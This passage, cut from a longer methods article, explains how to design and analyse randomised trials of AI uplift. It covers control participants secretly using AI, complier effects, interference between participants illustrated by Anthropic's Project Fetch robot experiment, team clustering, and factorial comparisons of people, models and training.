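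The ratio of success rates shrinks too. If 20% of people succeed without AI and 50% with it, the true ratio is 2.5. If 69% of the AI group and 20% of the control group use AI, the observed success rates would be about 41% and 26%, a ratio of 1.6.

When control participants use AI, the comparison can understate AI's harms as well as its benefits. In Shen and Tamkin's main trial of 52 people, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz about the library and the control group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. If a quarter of the control group had learned with AI, as in the second pilot, and everyone in the AI group had too, the expected gap would have been about 13 points instead of 17.

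### Working back to the effect of use

Dividing the intention-to-treat difference by the gap in use gives the complier effect, which is the average effect on people whose use follows their assignment. In the example, 14.7/0.49 recovers the original 30 points. The division is valid only under certain assumptions, which uplift studies can easily violate.

Assignment to the AI group must affect results only by changing whether people use AI. This condition fails if the AI group also receives training that is useful in itself. Suppose such training adds 3 points for everyone in the AI group and no control uses AI. The observed difference is then 23.7 points, and dividing by 0.69 gives 34, which overstates the effect of the model. The company trial of developers avoided this problem by training everyone before assigning them to groups.

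Always-users must also get the same benefit from AI in either group, which is doubtful if those in the control group have to hide their use. Someone who sneaks two questions on her phone gets less help than she would from an hour of open use. If open use raises each always-user's score by 10 points more than hidden use does, the observed difference between the groups rises from 14.7 to 16.7 points. The formula wrongly attributes the extra 2 points to the compliers and gives an effect of 34 points instead of 30.

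The formula also assumes that nobody uses AI only when it is forbidden, and such people are probably rare. Undetected AI use by controls is a more serious worry. If 20% of controls use AI and the researcher detects only half of them, she will divide 14.7 by 0.59 and report 25 points. The formula also requires that participants not affect one another, but people who share a laboratory or classroom often do.

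The complier effect describes only compliers, even when every assumption holds. A trial cannot measure AI's effect on always-users, because they use AI whichever group they are assigned to. They may be the people who benefit most from AI, and they may resemble the developers who avoided METR's no-AI tasks.

### An experiment with 211 undergraduates

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, monitored AI use more closely than most studies do. Students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI and those forbidden to use it worked in separate computer labs, each with two proctors. Every computer in the AI-allowed lab had a ChatGPT account open, and the researchers read the accounts' logs afterwards. They also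 surveyed students a week later about what they had used.

About 68% of the AI-allowed students used the free chatbot account (69% in Contractor and Reyes's March 2026 conference version), compared with a recorded 1% of the control group. Nearly a third of the AI-allowed students did not use the account, although more than 80% of students at the college used AI at the time.

Everyone took a test without AI straight after the learning phase, and the AI-allowed group scored 6.7 percentage points higher (the intention-to-treat difference). The rate of AI use differed by 67.3 points between the groups, so the complier effect is 6.7/0.673, or 10.0 points. This larger estimate is no more certain, because the division increases the margin of error in the same proportion. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 13 points for the intention-to-treat difference and from 0.6 to 19 for the complier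 effect.

Both estimates are useful. A college can permit AI but can't make students use it, so the 6.7-point estimate is closer to the effect of changing its rules. The 10-point estimate is more relevant to a student deciding whether to use the chatbot.

The near-zero figure for AI use in the control group may be too low. Control students had no ChatGPT account from the researchers, so the logs could not record their use, and the evidence about them comes from proctors and from the 2% who admitted using AI. Their computers opened on Google, where they may have seen AI summaries without breaking a rule. An AI detector also flagged 12.8% of the control group's text as AI-written, but only 4.0% a week later, when nobody was allowed AI. Contractor and Reyes suggest that the 12.8% reflects a mixture of hidden use, false alarms and students who naturally write like a chatbot. The drop to 4.0%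 makes some hidden use more plausible, although the later essay was also a different task, written without sources. If 10% of control students had secretly used AI, the complier effect would be 11.5 points.

Cheating on the test itself biases the estimate in the other direction. Proctors or the survey detected violations by about 17% of the AI-allowed students and 5% of the controls. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could explain up to about 2.2 of the 6.7 points. Removing those points would reduce the complier effect to 6.7. The AI-allowed group was still 5.1 points ahead on a different test a week later, so cheating on the first test is unlikely to account for the whole gain.

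### Why deleting rule-breakers makes things worse

Excluding or regrouping participants who broke the rules of their group abandons the random assignment, because these people differ from those who followed the rules. A per-protocol analysis excludes them, which researchers are often tempted to do when they discover that control participants used AI. An as-treated analysis moves them into the group that matches what they did.

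Suppose each group has 100 people. Half are strong and would score 60 without AI, and half are weak and would score 30. AI adds 10 points for everyone, and everyone in the AI group uses it. In the control group, 20 of the 50 weak people cheat by using AI.

| Analysis | AI average | Control average | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | 55 | 47 | 8 |
| Per-protocol, deleting the 20 cheats | 55 | 48.75 | 6.25 |
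| As-treated, moving the 20 cheats | 52.5 | 48.75 | 3.75 |
| Complier effect, 8/0.8 | – | – | 10 |

Excluding the control participants who used AI removes weak people from the control group only, which makes unaided work look better than it is. Moving them to the AI group biases the comparison further because it adds weak people there. Both corrections give estimates further from the true effect than leaving everyone in their assigned group. If 20 strong control participants had used AI instead, the per-protocol estimate would be 13.75, while the intention-to-treat difference would still be 8 and the complier effect 10. Researchers usually don't know whether the control participants who used AI were strong or weak, so they can't tell whether a per-protocol estimate is too high or too low.

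In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of software maintenance with about 150 participants, one developer in the no-AI group reported using AI. The researchers moved that person's solution to the AI group after checking that the developer's experience with AI was similar to that group's. Moving one person hardly matters in a study of that size, but it would remove a fifth of the data from a control group of five.

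Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed monitoring control participants and removing those who break the rules. Monitoring is valuable because the formula requires an estimate of p₀, but removing participants loses the benefit of randomisation. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* give better advice, which is to track actual use, make intention-to-treat the main analysis and report the complier effect as a check. They also recommend registering any exclusions in advance. This prevents a team from choosing exclusions that suit its results, but a rule that removes participants for cheating is just as biased when it is registered in advance.

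The complier effect is also unstable in very small trials. If seven of ten people in the AI group use AI and two of ten in the control group do, the gap in use is 50 percentage points with a standard error of about 19. The complier effect is the intention-to-treat difference divided by this gap, so the estimate can vary widely. It is safer to report the intention-to-treat difference alongside the raw counts of who used AI.

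### Do heavier users gain more?

A creative-writing experiment in Venice shows how hard it is to learn from differences in AI use within the AI group. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to write about what they would create if they could make things with their thoughts alone. The researchers gave 212 participants access to ChatGPT, and between 68% and 82% of these used it, depending on the payment scheme. Four independent readers rated each text from 1 to 10 without knowing who had access to ChatGPT.

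After adjusting for several characteristics, Atzori and colleagues found that access to AI raised the average rating by 0.30 points. People who sent at least one query scored 0.41 points above the control group, while those with access who sent none scored 0.08 below it. They conclude that the gain came entirely from active use.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one, although the reading is natural and fits the assumption that access does nothing for people who ignore it. Only about 49 people had access without using it, and the 95% interval for their difference from the control group runs from about −0.5 to +0.4, which doesn't rule out a gain nearly as large as that of the users. These people also chose not to use the AI, rather than being assigned not to. Participants were less likely to use it if they owned more books, and more likely if they had used AI more often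 in the past year. Contractor and Reyes likewise found that frequent past use was the best predictor of who opened the chatbot.

The adjustment is also a problem because one of the characteristics was text length. AI access made texts about 84 characters longer, so holding length constant removes part of the AI's effect. Without the adjustment, the gain from access was 0.40 points. About 77% of those with access used it, which gives a complier effect of roughly 0.5 points if no control participant had AI.

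The number of queries is an even less reliable measure of benefit. In the Venice data, ratings rose with the number of queries up to about eight and then fell. But participants chose how many to send, and people who are struggling may keep asking. Suppose AI adds 30 points to everyone's score, regardless of how much they use it. Strong writers, who would score 60 alone, send two queries, and weak writers, who would score 20 alone, send ten. Light users then average 90 and heavy users 50, and a researcher could conclude that the eight extra queries lowered scores by 40 points when they had no effect. If keen and capable people asked the most questions, the same comparison would make heavy use look beneficial.

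To find out whether more use helps, a researcher has to randomise how much people can use the model. Atzori and colleagues cite an earlier business-plan experiment that limited the number of queries and also found the best results at a moderate number, which makes their own pattern more believable.

Comparisons between styles of AI use need similar caution. Shen and Tamkin sorted AI users into six patterns and found that those who only asked conceptual questions (seven people) did much better on the quiz than those who had the AI write all their code (four people). These groups are small, and people who want to understand a library may both ask better questions and learn more anyway.

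In studies of dangerous capabilities, light use also matters because an intention-to-treat estimate may be accurate for the participants and still understate what a determined, practised user could do. Several experts who worked on the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) said that AI groups often use the model less than researchers expect, for instance because participants don't know they can upload photographs of a laboratory experiment. Others had seen participants rely on the model so much that they forgot about the internet. Training participants before the trial addresses the risk of underestimation better than picking out the heaviest users afterwards.

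### Safeguards and what they miss

| Safeguard | Stops or detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised devices | Open chatbot use during a session | Quick or hidden use, and anything at home |
| Network blocking | Known AI sites and AI search summaries | New tools, and personal phones on mobile data |
| Screen recording | Chatbots on screen and pasted answers | A second device |
| Incentives | Cheating by people who respond to money | Accidental use, and cheating that pays better than honesty |
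| Penalty-free disclosure | Use at any time, on any device | Use that people forget, fail to recognise or still conceal |

Blocking is the main defence against accidental AI use, because participants can't avoid an AI search summary they don't expect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* supplied participants with laptops and smartphones, and put firewalls on both the devices and the network. Giving participants a phone for the study leaves them less reason to use their own. Researchers still have to keep the list of blocked tools up to date throughout the trial.

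Proctors and self-reports can identify different rule-breakers. In Contractor and Reyes's control group, proctors caught 2.9% of students during the test and 2.0% admitted unauthorised AI use. Together these made up 4.9% of students, so nobody was in both groups. A team relying on either method alone would have missed a large part of the known violations, though the numbers are tiny and the two methods cover somewhat different offences.

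People underreport their AI use even when they have nothing to hide. A week later, about 62% of the students who were allowed to use AI said they had used it, but the logs showed that 68% had. It would probably help to ask on the same day and to name the tools, including search summaries and writing aids that people may not think of as AI.

Paskov and colleagues note that paying for good performance makes participants try harder, as real users would, but also gives controls a reason to cheat. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant. They ranked participants for payment only against others with the same AI access and level of education. Control participants therefore lost no money by lacking AI, although secretly using it would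 still have improved their rank. A bonus for obeying the rules gives participants who broke them a reason to lie if it depends on what they admit. Researchers can instead fix everyone's payment before asking about AI use, and promise that the answer will not affect it.

Some of Paskov and colleagues' experts favoured such an amnesty partly so that researchers could exclude participants who admit using AI. These admissions are more useful as a lower limit on p₀, the share of controls who use AI. Suppose a trial finds a difference of 14.7 points with 69% use in the AI group, 5% of controls admit using AI, and screen recordings suggest the true share could be as high as 20%. The complier effect then lies between 23 and 30 points, before allowing for chance, and the researcher can report that range without excluding anyone.

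## Participants and staff who affect other people's work

Participants and trial staff can help, distract or discourage other participants, even when everyone follows the rules on AI use. In groups of five, one such incident can make a useless model appear to add 40 percentage points.

### The no-interference assumption

A participant has just two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), only if nobody else's assignment affects her result. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. Without it, her result is Y(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₙ), where each Z indicates whether one person has the model. In a trial with two groups of five, she could have up to 252 potential outcomes, one for each possible assignment. Her uplift then has no single value, and might be 20 points if she works beside another AI user but 5 if she works beside a control participant who keeps interrupting her.

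People can affect one another without communicating. *Ten Rules for Conducting Retrospective Pharmacoepidemiological Analyses* gives the example of a patient who is cured by treatment, which frees hospital resources for an untreated patient in the next room. Similarly, if AI users in a laboratory trial ask the supervisor fewer questions, she has more time for the control group.

The direction of the error depends on who gains and who loses.

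| Episode | Immediate effect | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| A control participant fixes an AI user's work | AI group does better, and the helper may do worse | Too high |
| An AI user passes answers to a control participant | Control group does better | Too low |
| Staff give a hint to the control group only | Control group does better | Too low |
| Staff give a hint to the AI group only | AI group does better | Too high |
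| The AI group disrupts the control group | Control group does worse | Too high |
| The control group disrupts the AI group | AI group does worse | Too low |
| Control participants lose heart because others have AI | Control group does worse | Too high |
| Control participants work harder to match the AI users | Control group does better | Too low |

The last two rows come from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which calls them resentful demoralisation and compensatory rivalry. The rows about help apply only when the help improves the recipient's score. If an AI user passes a wrong answer from the chatbot to a control participant, that participant's score falls and the uplift looks too high.

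### A control participant who steps in

Suppose ten people attempt a laboratory task, five of them using a model that has no effect on their performance. If nobody helped anyone else, two people in each group would succeed. But one of the two capable control participants notices that the AI user at the next bench is about to ruin his sample, and she spends an hour helping him save it. He succeeds, while she runs out of time and fails. Three of the five AI users and one of the five control participants therefore succeed, so the model appears to raise the success rate by 40 percentage points.

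This example is constructed, and no published uplift study appears to report a control participant rescuing an AI user. The counts happen to match the first-try results at Los Alamos, but such a rescue can't explain those results because Romero-Severson and colleagues kept their participants apart. Experts did, however, help people in both groups who got stuck.

The rescue adds a success to one group and removes one from the other. In groups of n people, this shifts the difference in success rates by 2/n, which is 40 percentage points in groups of five, 25 in groups of eight and 4 in groups of 50. A single rescue therefore has less effect in a larger trial. But if rescues happen at a constant rate, a trial with ten times as many people will have ten times as many rescues, and the error will stay the same size.

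Whether rescues cause bias or only noise depends on who helps whom. Suppose one of the ten would rescue a particular neighbour regardless of which groups they were in. Random assignment puts the helper in the control group and the neighbour in the AI group 28% of the time, the reverse 28% of the time, and both in the same group 44% of the time. The rescue shifts the difference between the groups by +40, −40 or 0 points respectively. The average error is therefore zero, though any one trial can be badly wrong.

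The error becomes systematic when the model affects who needs help or who has time to give it. If AI users finish early and help the control group, the uplift will look too small. If the model leads its users into obvious mistakes, people nearby may step in more often, which would make a bad model look better than it is.

### Project Fetch

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), staff helped one team, and one team disrupted the other. In August 2025, Anthropic brought eight of its researchers and engineers to a warehouse and randomly divided them into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, and the other could use the internet but not Claude. Both had one day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball.

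In the first phase, the teams steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller, and Anthropic expected no uplift. In the second, they had to connect their own computers to the robot, get data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program for steering it to the ball. In the third, they had to write software that let the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

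The Claude team completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. Neither completed the final task, although the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around. On the tasks both teams completed, the Claude team took about half as long. *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a rerun with a newer model working alone. It gives the original teams' totals for four programming tasks as 181 minutes with Claude and 361 without.

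Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. Once the team without Claude had a video connection, it wrote its steering program and worked out how to track the robot's position faster than the Claude team did. But its steering program was harder to use because it showed occasional still images instead of live video. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. It had almost solved the tracking problem, with only the coordinates flipped, but switched to a different approach before coming back to fix the error.

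The team without Claude believed incorrect information online and rejected the easiest way to connect to the robot. After watching it struggle for some time, the organisers "took pity on them and gave them a hint". Only this team, the control group, benefited, so the hint by itself made the uplift from Claude look smaller. The effect could have been large, because every task after the first phase required a connection. Without the hint, the team might have found the answer ten minutes later, or it might have completed nothing beyond the first phase. The hint may therefore also have determined which tasks both teams completed and could be compared on time.

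A near collision had the opposite effect. The Claude team told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. The other team was still trying to connect to its own robot, so it may have lost only a few minutes of work, but Anthropic says the incident hurt that team's morale.

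The Claude team also got the only standalone controller, while the other team had to download a phone app. The Claude team was faster in the first phase, although it didn't use Claude there. The unequal controllers are a difference in equipment rather than interference, and they don't affect the totals of 181 and 361 minutes, which exclude that phase.

A couple of participants had entered Lego robotics competitions at school. Anthropic considers this a minimal confound, which seems reasonable because school competitions probably gave them little help with connecting to a commercial robot. But Anthropic does not say which teams they were on, so readers can't tell which team any advantage favoured. If there were two of them, the chance that both ended up on the same team was 3 in 7, or 43%.

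Anthropic did not measure how much time the hint saved or how much was lost to the near collision, but assumed values show how much each could matter. The recorded times give a ratio of 2.0. If the hint saved two hours, the other team would have needed 481 minutes without it, for a ratio of 2.7. If the near collision delayed the team by half an hour, it would otherwise have needed 331 minutes, for a ratio of 1.8. With both corrections, the ratio is 2.5. The near collision would have had to delay the team by three hours to account for the whole gap, which is implausible.

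Anthropic acknowledges that one experiment with two teams is a small sample, that the experiment lasted one day and that the tasks had little practical value. The participants were volunteers from its staff who used Claude every day. The company expects a smaller gap among people less familiar with AI, who would need time to learn to use Claude and would be less disoriented without it. Some members of the team without Claude said the day made them feel that their coding skills had declined. Anthropic also notes that the experiment didn't test whether Claude could do robotics work from start to finish.

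Claude may well have caused most of the difference between the teams, especially since the largest gains came where participants could see it helping. But a comparison of two teams can't establish how much of the gap would have appeared if neither had used Claude, so Anthropic's conclusion that the experiment demonstrated substantial uplift in robotics is too strong.

### Why four teammates are not four observations

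People on a team share a plan, equipment and mistakes. When the team without Claude rejected the easiest way to connect, all four members were stuck. Each team produced a single completion time for each task, so each task gives one observation per team rather than four.

Brown, Hedeker and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment*, analyse trials that, like this one, randomise individuals and then put them into groups. If a condition has only one group, researchers can't tell how much results would vary between groups, so they can't judge whether the difference between conditions is unusually large. The same problem arises if a statewide programme runs in one of two American states, even if researchers survey 10,000 people in each. Brown and colleagues describe this as essentially a study with a sample size of two.

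Medical researchers have made the mistake of using only one site per condition more than once. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, criticise a trial in Thailand that compared 41 patients at a hospital offering a treatment for depression with 41 at a hospital offering usual care. Degrees of freedom are the independent pieces of information left for estimating how much hospitals vary. In such a trial they equal the number of hospitals minus two, so this trial had none. Keller, Deemer and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, found the same flaw in a study that ran three exercise programmes and a control condition, each on a different campus.

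Project Fetch improves on these studies in one respect, because Anthropic formed its teams at random and so gave neither a systematic advantage in skill. The hospitals and campuses already differed before the research began. But random assignment doesn't show how much the performance of two teams of similar people would differ on a given day, and a single early mistake can delay a team by hours.

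With several teams in each group, researchers can measure how similar teammates' results are. The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between teams:

ICC = σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_W²)

where σ_B² is the variance between teams and σ_W² is the variance among people on the same team. If σ² is the total variance, each pair of teammates has a covariance of ICC × σ². The sum of the results of m teammates therefore has a variance of mσ² + m(m − 1) × ICC × σ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the team's average:

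(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which working in teams increases the variance. Suppose 40 people work in ten teams of four and the ICC is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 40 people provide as much information as about 21 people working independently. If the ICC were 1, they would provide as much as ten. If the ICC were 0.3 and the model had no effect, an analysis that ignored the teams would give a significant result roughly 15% of the time instead of 5%.

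When groups are large, ignoring them in the analysis produces more false positives even if the ICC is small. Brown and colleagues simulated trials in which participants in one condition worked in groups of 40 and those in the other worked individually. Ignoring the groups raised the false positive rate by about half when the ICC was 0.01, and to about five times the correct rate when the ICC was 0.1.

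*Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials* (Kahan and Morris, 2013) shows that researchers need to account for groups when both results and treatment assignments are correlated within them. In Project Fetch, everyone on a team had the same assignment. If Anthropic had instead given Claude to two people on each team, differences between the teams would have largely cancelled out, but interference would have been much worse because teammates would have shared whatever Claude told them.

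AI may also change how much teammates influence one another. In Project Fetch, each member of the Claude team worked mainly with their own copy of the model, while the team without Claude planned together more and asked 44% more questions. If AI users generally work more independently, the ICC will differ between the assisted and unassisted groups, and researchers should estimate it separately for each.

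### A p-value of 0.0017 from two teams

Anthropic also had Claude write a program that counted emotional words in recordings of the teams. The team without Claude used more negative language, by 2.16 standard deviations (p = 0.0017). The difference in net emotion (positive minus negative words) was not significant (p = 0.27).

The p-values come from a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the observations and checks whether one group's tend to rank higher. Anthropic does not say what it counted as an observation. It was probably a stretch of conversation, and it cannot have been a person, because each team had only four members. Even if every member of one team had been more negative than every member of the other, the exact two-sided p-value would be 2/70, or 0.029. Anthropic used an approximation to the exact test, which, with equal numbers on each side, can give a value as low as 0.0017 only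 if there are at least seven observations per team.

If so, the p-value means that negative words were more common in one team's conversations than chance would explain if every stretch were independent. The stretches were not independent, because a team that cannot connect to its robot all morning will sound frustrated in one stretch after another. Dividing the morning more finely would produce more observations but no new information about the effect of Claude.

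If each team counts as one observation, there are only two possible assignments, because either team could have been given Claude. The two-sided p-value from an exact test is therefore 1 whatever the teams said. The recordings show how these two teams sounded that day, but they can't separate the effect of lacking Claude from other causes, such as the near collision, which Anthropic includes among the reasons for the unhappy team's mood.

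### Separate rooms and whole teams

Giving each participant a separate room prevents most accidental interference, and it is the simplest solution if people do the work alone in real life. Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners suggested physical separation, staggered sessions and recruiting people from scattered places. Staggered sessions work less well if early participants can tell later ones what to expect.

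Putting all the AI users in one room and all the control participants in another stops answers passing between the groups but creates a new confound, because a noisy room or a more helpful supervisor affects the whole group. Researchers can avoid this by running several small sessions for each group and rotating the rooms and supervisors.

To estimate the effect of AI on teams, researchers should randomise whole teams. Keller and colleagues say that each condition needs at least two groups, but with only two per condition, an exact test cannot reach the conventional 5% threshold.

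| Teams in each condition | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |

Project Fetch would therefore need at least eight teams, or 32 people in teams of four, to reach this threshold. Adding people to the existing two teams would not help. Even with eight teams, the result would be significant only if every team with Claude beat every team without it.

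Sometimes the spillover is worth measuring. A firm that gives AI to half its staff would want to count the benefit to colleagues who borrow AI-written templates. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes a two-stage design for a similar problem, since vaccinating some people can protect others. The design assumes partial interference, meaning that people can affect others in their own group but not people in other groups.

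In an uplift study, researchers could randomly assign offices either to have no AI users or to give the model to a random half of their staff. Suppose the average score is 40 in offices without AI, while in mixed offices it is 48 for people without the model and 60 for people with it. Comparing the two groups within the mixed offices gives an uplift of 12 points. Compared with offices without AI, AI users gain 20 points and their colleagues gain 8, so the average gain across the mixed offices is 14. A firm that saw only the 12-point figure would miss the benefit to colleagues.

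### Scripted help and early scoring

The organisers of Project Fetch gave their hint out of sympathy after watching people fail for a long time. But staff who decide for themselves when to help may treat the groups differently. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* give the example of a researcher who is enthusiastic about AI and gives the AI group a fuller introduction. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a clear standard for how observers interact with participants.

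Staff can follow a script that sets when they help and what they say. For example, they could give a card naming the easiest method to anyone who has not connected to the robot after 90 minutes. Staff should log the time, recipient and exact wording of any help they give in both groups. When the script doesn't cover a question, a helper in another room could reply by text without knowing whether the person asking has AI, unless the question reveals it.

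Applying the same rules to both groups won't give them the same amount of help. If AI makes people less likely to get stuck, more control participants than AI-group participants will reach the 90-minute mark and receive the card. The trial then measures uplift among people who can get that card when they need it, and the log records how often each group used it.

Researchers can compare what participants achieve without staff help by saving and scoring everyone's work before staff intervene. A record made just before the hint in Project Fetch would have shown what each team had achieved by itself. However, the main comparison should not be timed to the hint, because staff tend to step in when someone is doing unusually badly. It is better to score all participants at times fixed in advance, such as every hour, and report who had already received help at each point. If the first scheduled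 hint comes at 90 minutes, the one-hour scores measure work done without staff help in both groups.

### When someone intervenes anyway

The guidelines also recommend defining rule violations in advance, with examples, and having reviewers judge them without knowing which group is which. The choice of analysis rule can greatly affect the results, as the constructed rescue example shows.

| How researchers handle the rescue | AI group | Control group | Apparent uplift |
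|---|---|---|---|
| Count the results as they happened | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40 points |
| Exclude the helper and the person she helped | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25 points |
| Count the person she helped as a failure | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20 points |
| Do that, and also give the helper extra time, in which she succeeds | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 points |

An intention-to-treat analysis gives the first result because it doesn't remove the effect of the help. Excluding both people still gives 25 points, even though each group loses one member, because it removes a capable control participant and a struggling AI user.

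Only the last rule gives the true uplift of zero, and it works only if staff notice the rescue in time to extend the helper's session. If they find out later, they can't know whether she would have succeeded with the extra hour or whether the participant she helped would have failed without her. The uplift without the rescue could then be anywhere from 0 to 40 points, before allowing for chance. Researchers should report that range next to the intention-to-treat result and describe what happened.

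Staff sometimes have to intervene without waiting for a script, for example by grabbing a robot that is about to hit someone. The trial's rules can still require them to stop the clock for both teams and restart it only when everyone is ready to work again. This makes up for the lost time but may not restore participants' concentration.

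## Separating the model's contribution from the person's

A trial with an AI group and a control group measures the effect of giving people access to a model, but not how much of the AI group's work the model supplied. Suppose novices average 20 points on a task with the internet alone and 50 with the internet and a model. The uplift would be 30 points whether they copied the answers of a model that would score 50 by itself, improved on the answers of one that would score 35, or made the answers of one that would score 65 worse.

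If the model would score 65 on its own, novices could gain another 15 points by trusting it more, so the trial understates how much the model could soon help them. If it would score 35 on its own, the result depends on how well people use it, and a trial with less careful participants might find much less uplift.

### Which groups answer which question

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three groups: people alone, the AI alone, and people with AI. Researchers can also test experts without AI, novices with a human helper, and novices trained in the task but without the model. Suppose the model alone averages 65 points, experts 55, novices with a helper 45, and trained novices 40.

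| Comparison | Question | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with model, novice with internet | How much does access to the model help? | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Novice with model, model alone | Does the person improve on the model's own work? | 50 − 65 = −15 |
| Novice with model, expert | Does the model bring a novice up to expert level? | 50 − 55 = −5 |
| Novice with model, novice with helper | Does the model help more than a person would? | 50 − 45 = 5 |
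| Novice with model, trained novice | Does the model help more than a course would? | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Model alone, expert | Could the model do the expert's job on this task? | 65 − 55 = 10 |

Vaccaro and colleagues also define a synergy ratio, which is the score of people with AI divided by the score of people alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. Here the synergy ratio is 50/65, or 0.77, and the uplift ratio is 50/20, or 2.5. People therefore scored much higher with AI than without it, but lower than the AI did alone.

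The model-alone group is the easiest to add because it needs no participants. Researchers still have to choose its prompt, its tools and the number of runs, and decide how to score a refusal, which a person could get around by rephrasing the question. The group may be impossible in a laboratory task because a chatbot cannot handle equipment.

Experts need the same time and materials as the novices, or the comparison will partly measure differences in time and materials. A trial that uses human helpers needs several, because if one helper assists everyone, the result depends on how good that helper is.

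### When people do worse than the model

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it. Only 171 results included a score for the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

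Part of that shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because the higher of two noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. If people, the AI and the combination were all equally good, and each average came from ten scores, the combination would appear about 0.18 standard deviations worse than the higher of the other two. With 50 scores each, the error would be 0.08. This artefact probably does not explain the whole gap.

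The pattern also appears in medicine. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed six clinical settings and found that in all six, clinicians with a model did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. A hospital that only compared clinicians with and without the model would conclude that it should give them the model, without learning that the model did better by itself.

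People can add to a model's accuracy, though. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people alone and AI alone were about equally accurate, and three ways of combining them raised the odds of a correct answer to 2.6 to 2.8 times those of either alone. Combining two sources helps most when they are similarly good and make different mistakes.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models mathematically how AI assistance can raise or lower a person's accuracy. The effect depends on how accurate the AI is, how much of its evidence the person already has, and how much weight she gives the AI. If the AI's evidence largely repeats hers and she treats its agreement as independent confirmation, she counts the same evidence twice, and a stronger AI can make her less accurate. In the paper's data, AI raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage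 points even though they gave it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

### Training and AI in a two-by-two design

A factorial design varies two things independently. For example, researchers could randomise who gets access to a model and, separately, who gets training in the task, which makes four groups.

| | No model | Model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20 | 50 |
| Training | 40 | 60 |

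The model adds 30 points for untrained people and 20 for trained people. Its main effect is the average of these, 25 points. Training adds 20 points without the model and 10 with it, a main effect of 15. The interaction is the difference between the two uplifts:

(60 − 40) − (50 − 20) = −10.

The interaction is negative because the model and the training partly replace each other. If their effects had added up, trained people with the model would have scored 70.

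A trial that compared only a group given both the model and training with a group given neither would show a difference of 40 points. The model accounts for 30 of those points if it is added first, and 20 if it is added after training. Either the model or training could have supplied the 10-point difference between those figures, so no analysis can credit it to one alone.

The design is efficient because each main effect is estimated from every participant. With 80 people and a standard deviation of 20 points within each group, the standard error is 4.5 points for a main effect and 8.9 for the interaction. About 24 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the model's main effect of 25 points, but detecting the interaction of −10 points would take about 500. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends calculating power for interactions before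 a trial starts. Researchers running a small trial should report the four averages and state that the interaction is barely measurable.

The main effect of 25 points applies only to an even mix of trained and untrained people. If training takes two hours, untrained participants should spend two hours on something unrelated, so that tiredness and time with the researchers are the same for everyone.

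When people receive the model can matter as much as whether they do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a study in which non-experts wrote plans for simulated attacks. One group worked without a model on the first day and revised its plans with one on the second. The other two groups worked only on the first day, one without a model and one with it. Comparing first-day plans measures "generative uplift", the model's help in creating a plan. Comparing the first group's original and revised plans is meant to measure "revisionist uplift", the model's help in improving one. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so the second comparison also includes whatever people gained from a second day's work. A fourth group that revised its plans with only the internet would have made it possible to separate the two effects.

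### An experiment in which everyone had Copilot

A bundled treatment is a set of changes that a trial assigns as one package. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that compared ways of working with Microsoft's Copilot assistant among 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. All of them had Copilot, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped anyone.

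The employees worked in 194 pairs, each writing a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could work as they liked. The others had to meet by video, discuss the plan, and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. Plans averaged 15.6 points out of 22 for the pairs who worked as they liked and 10.7 for those who had to use the set method.

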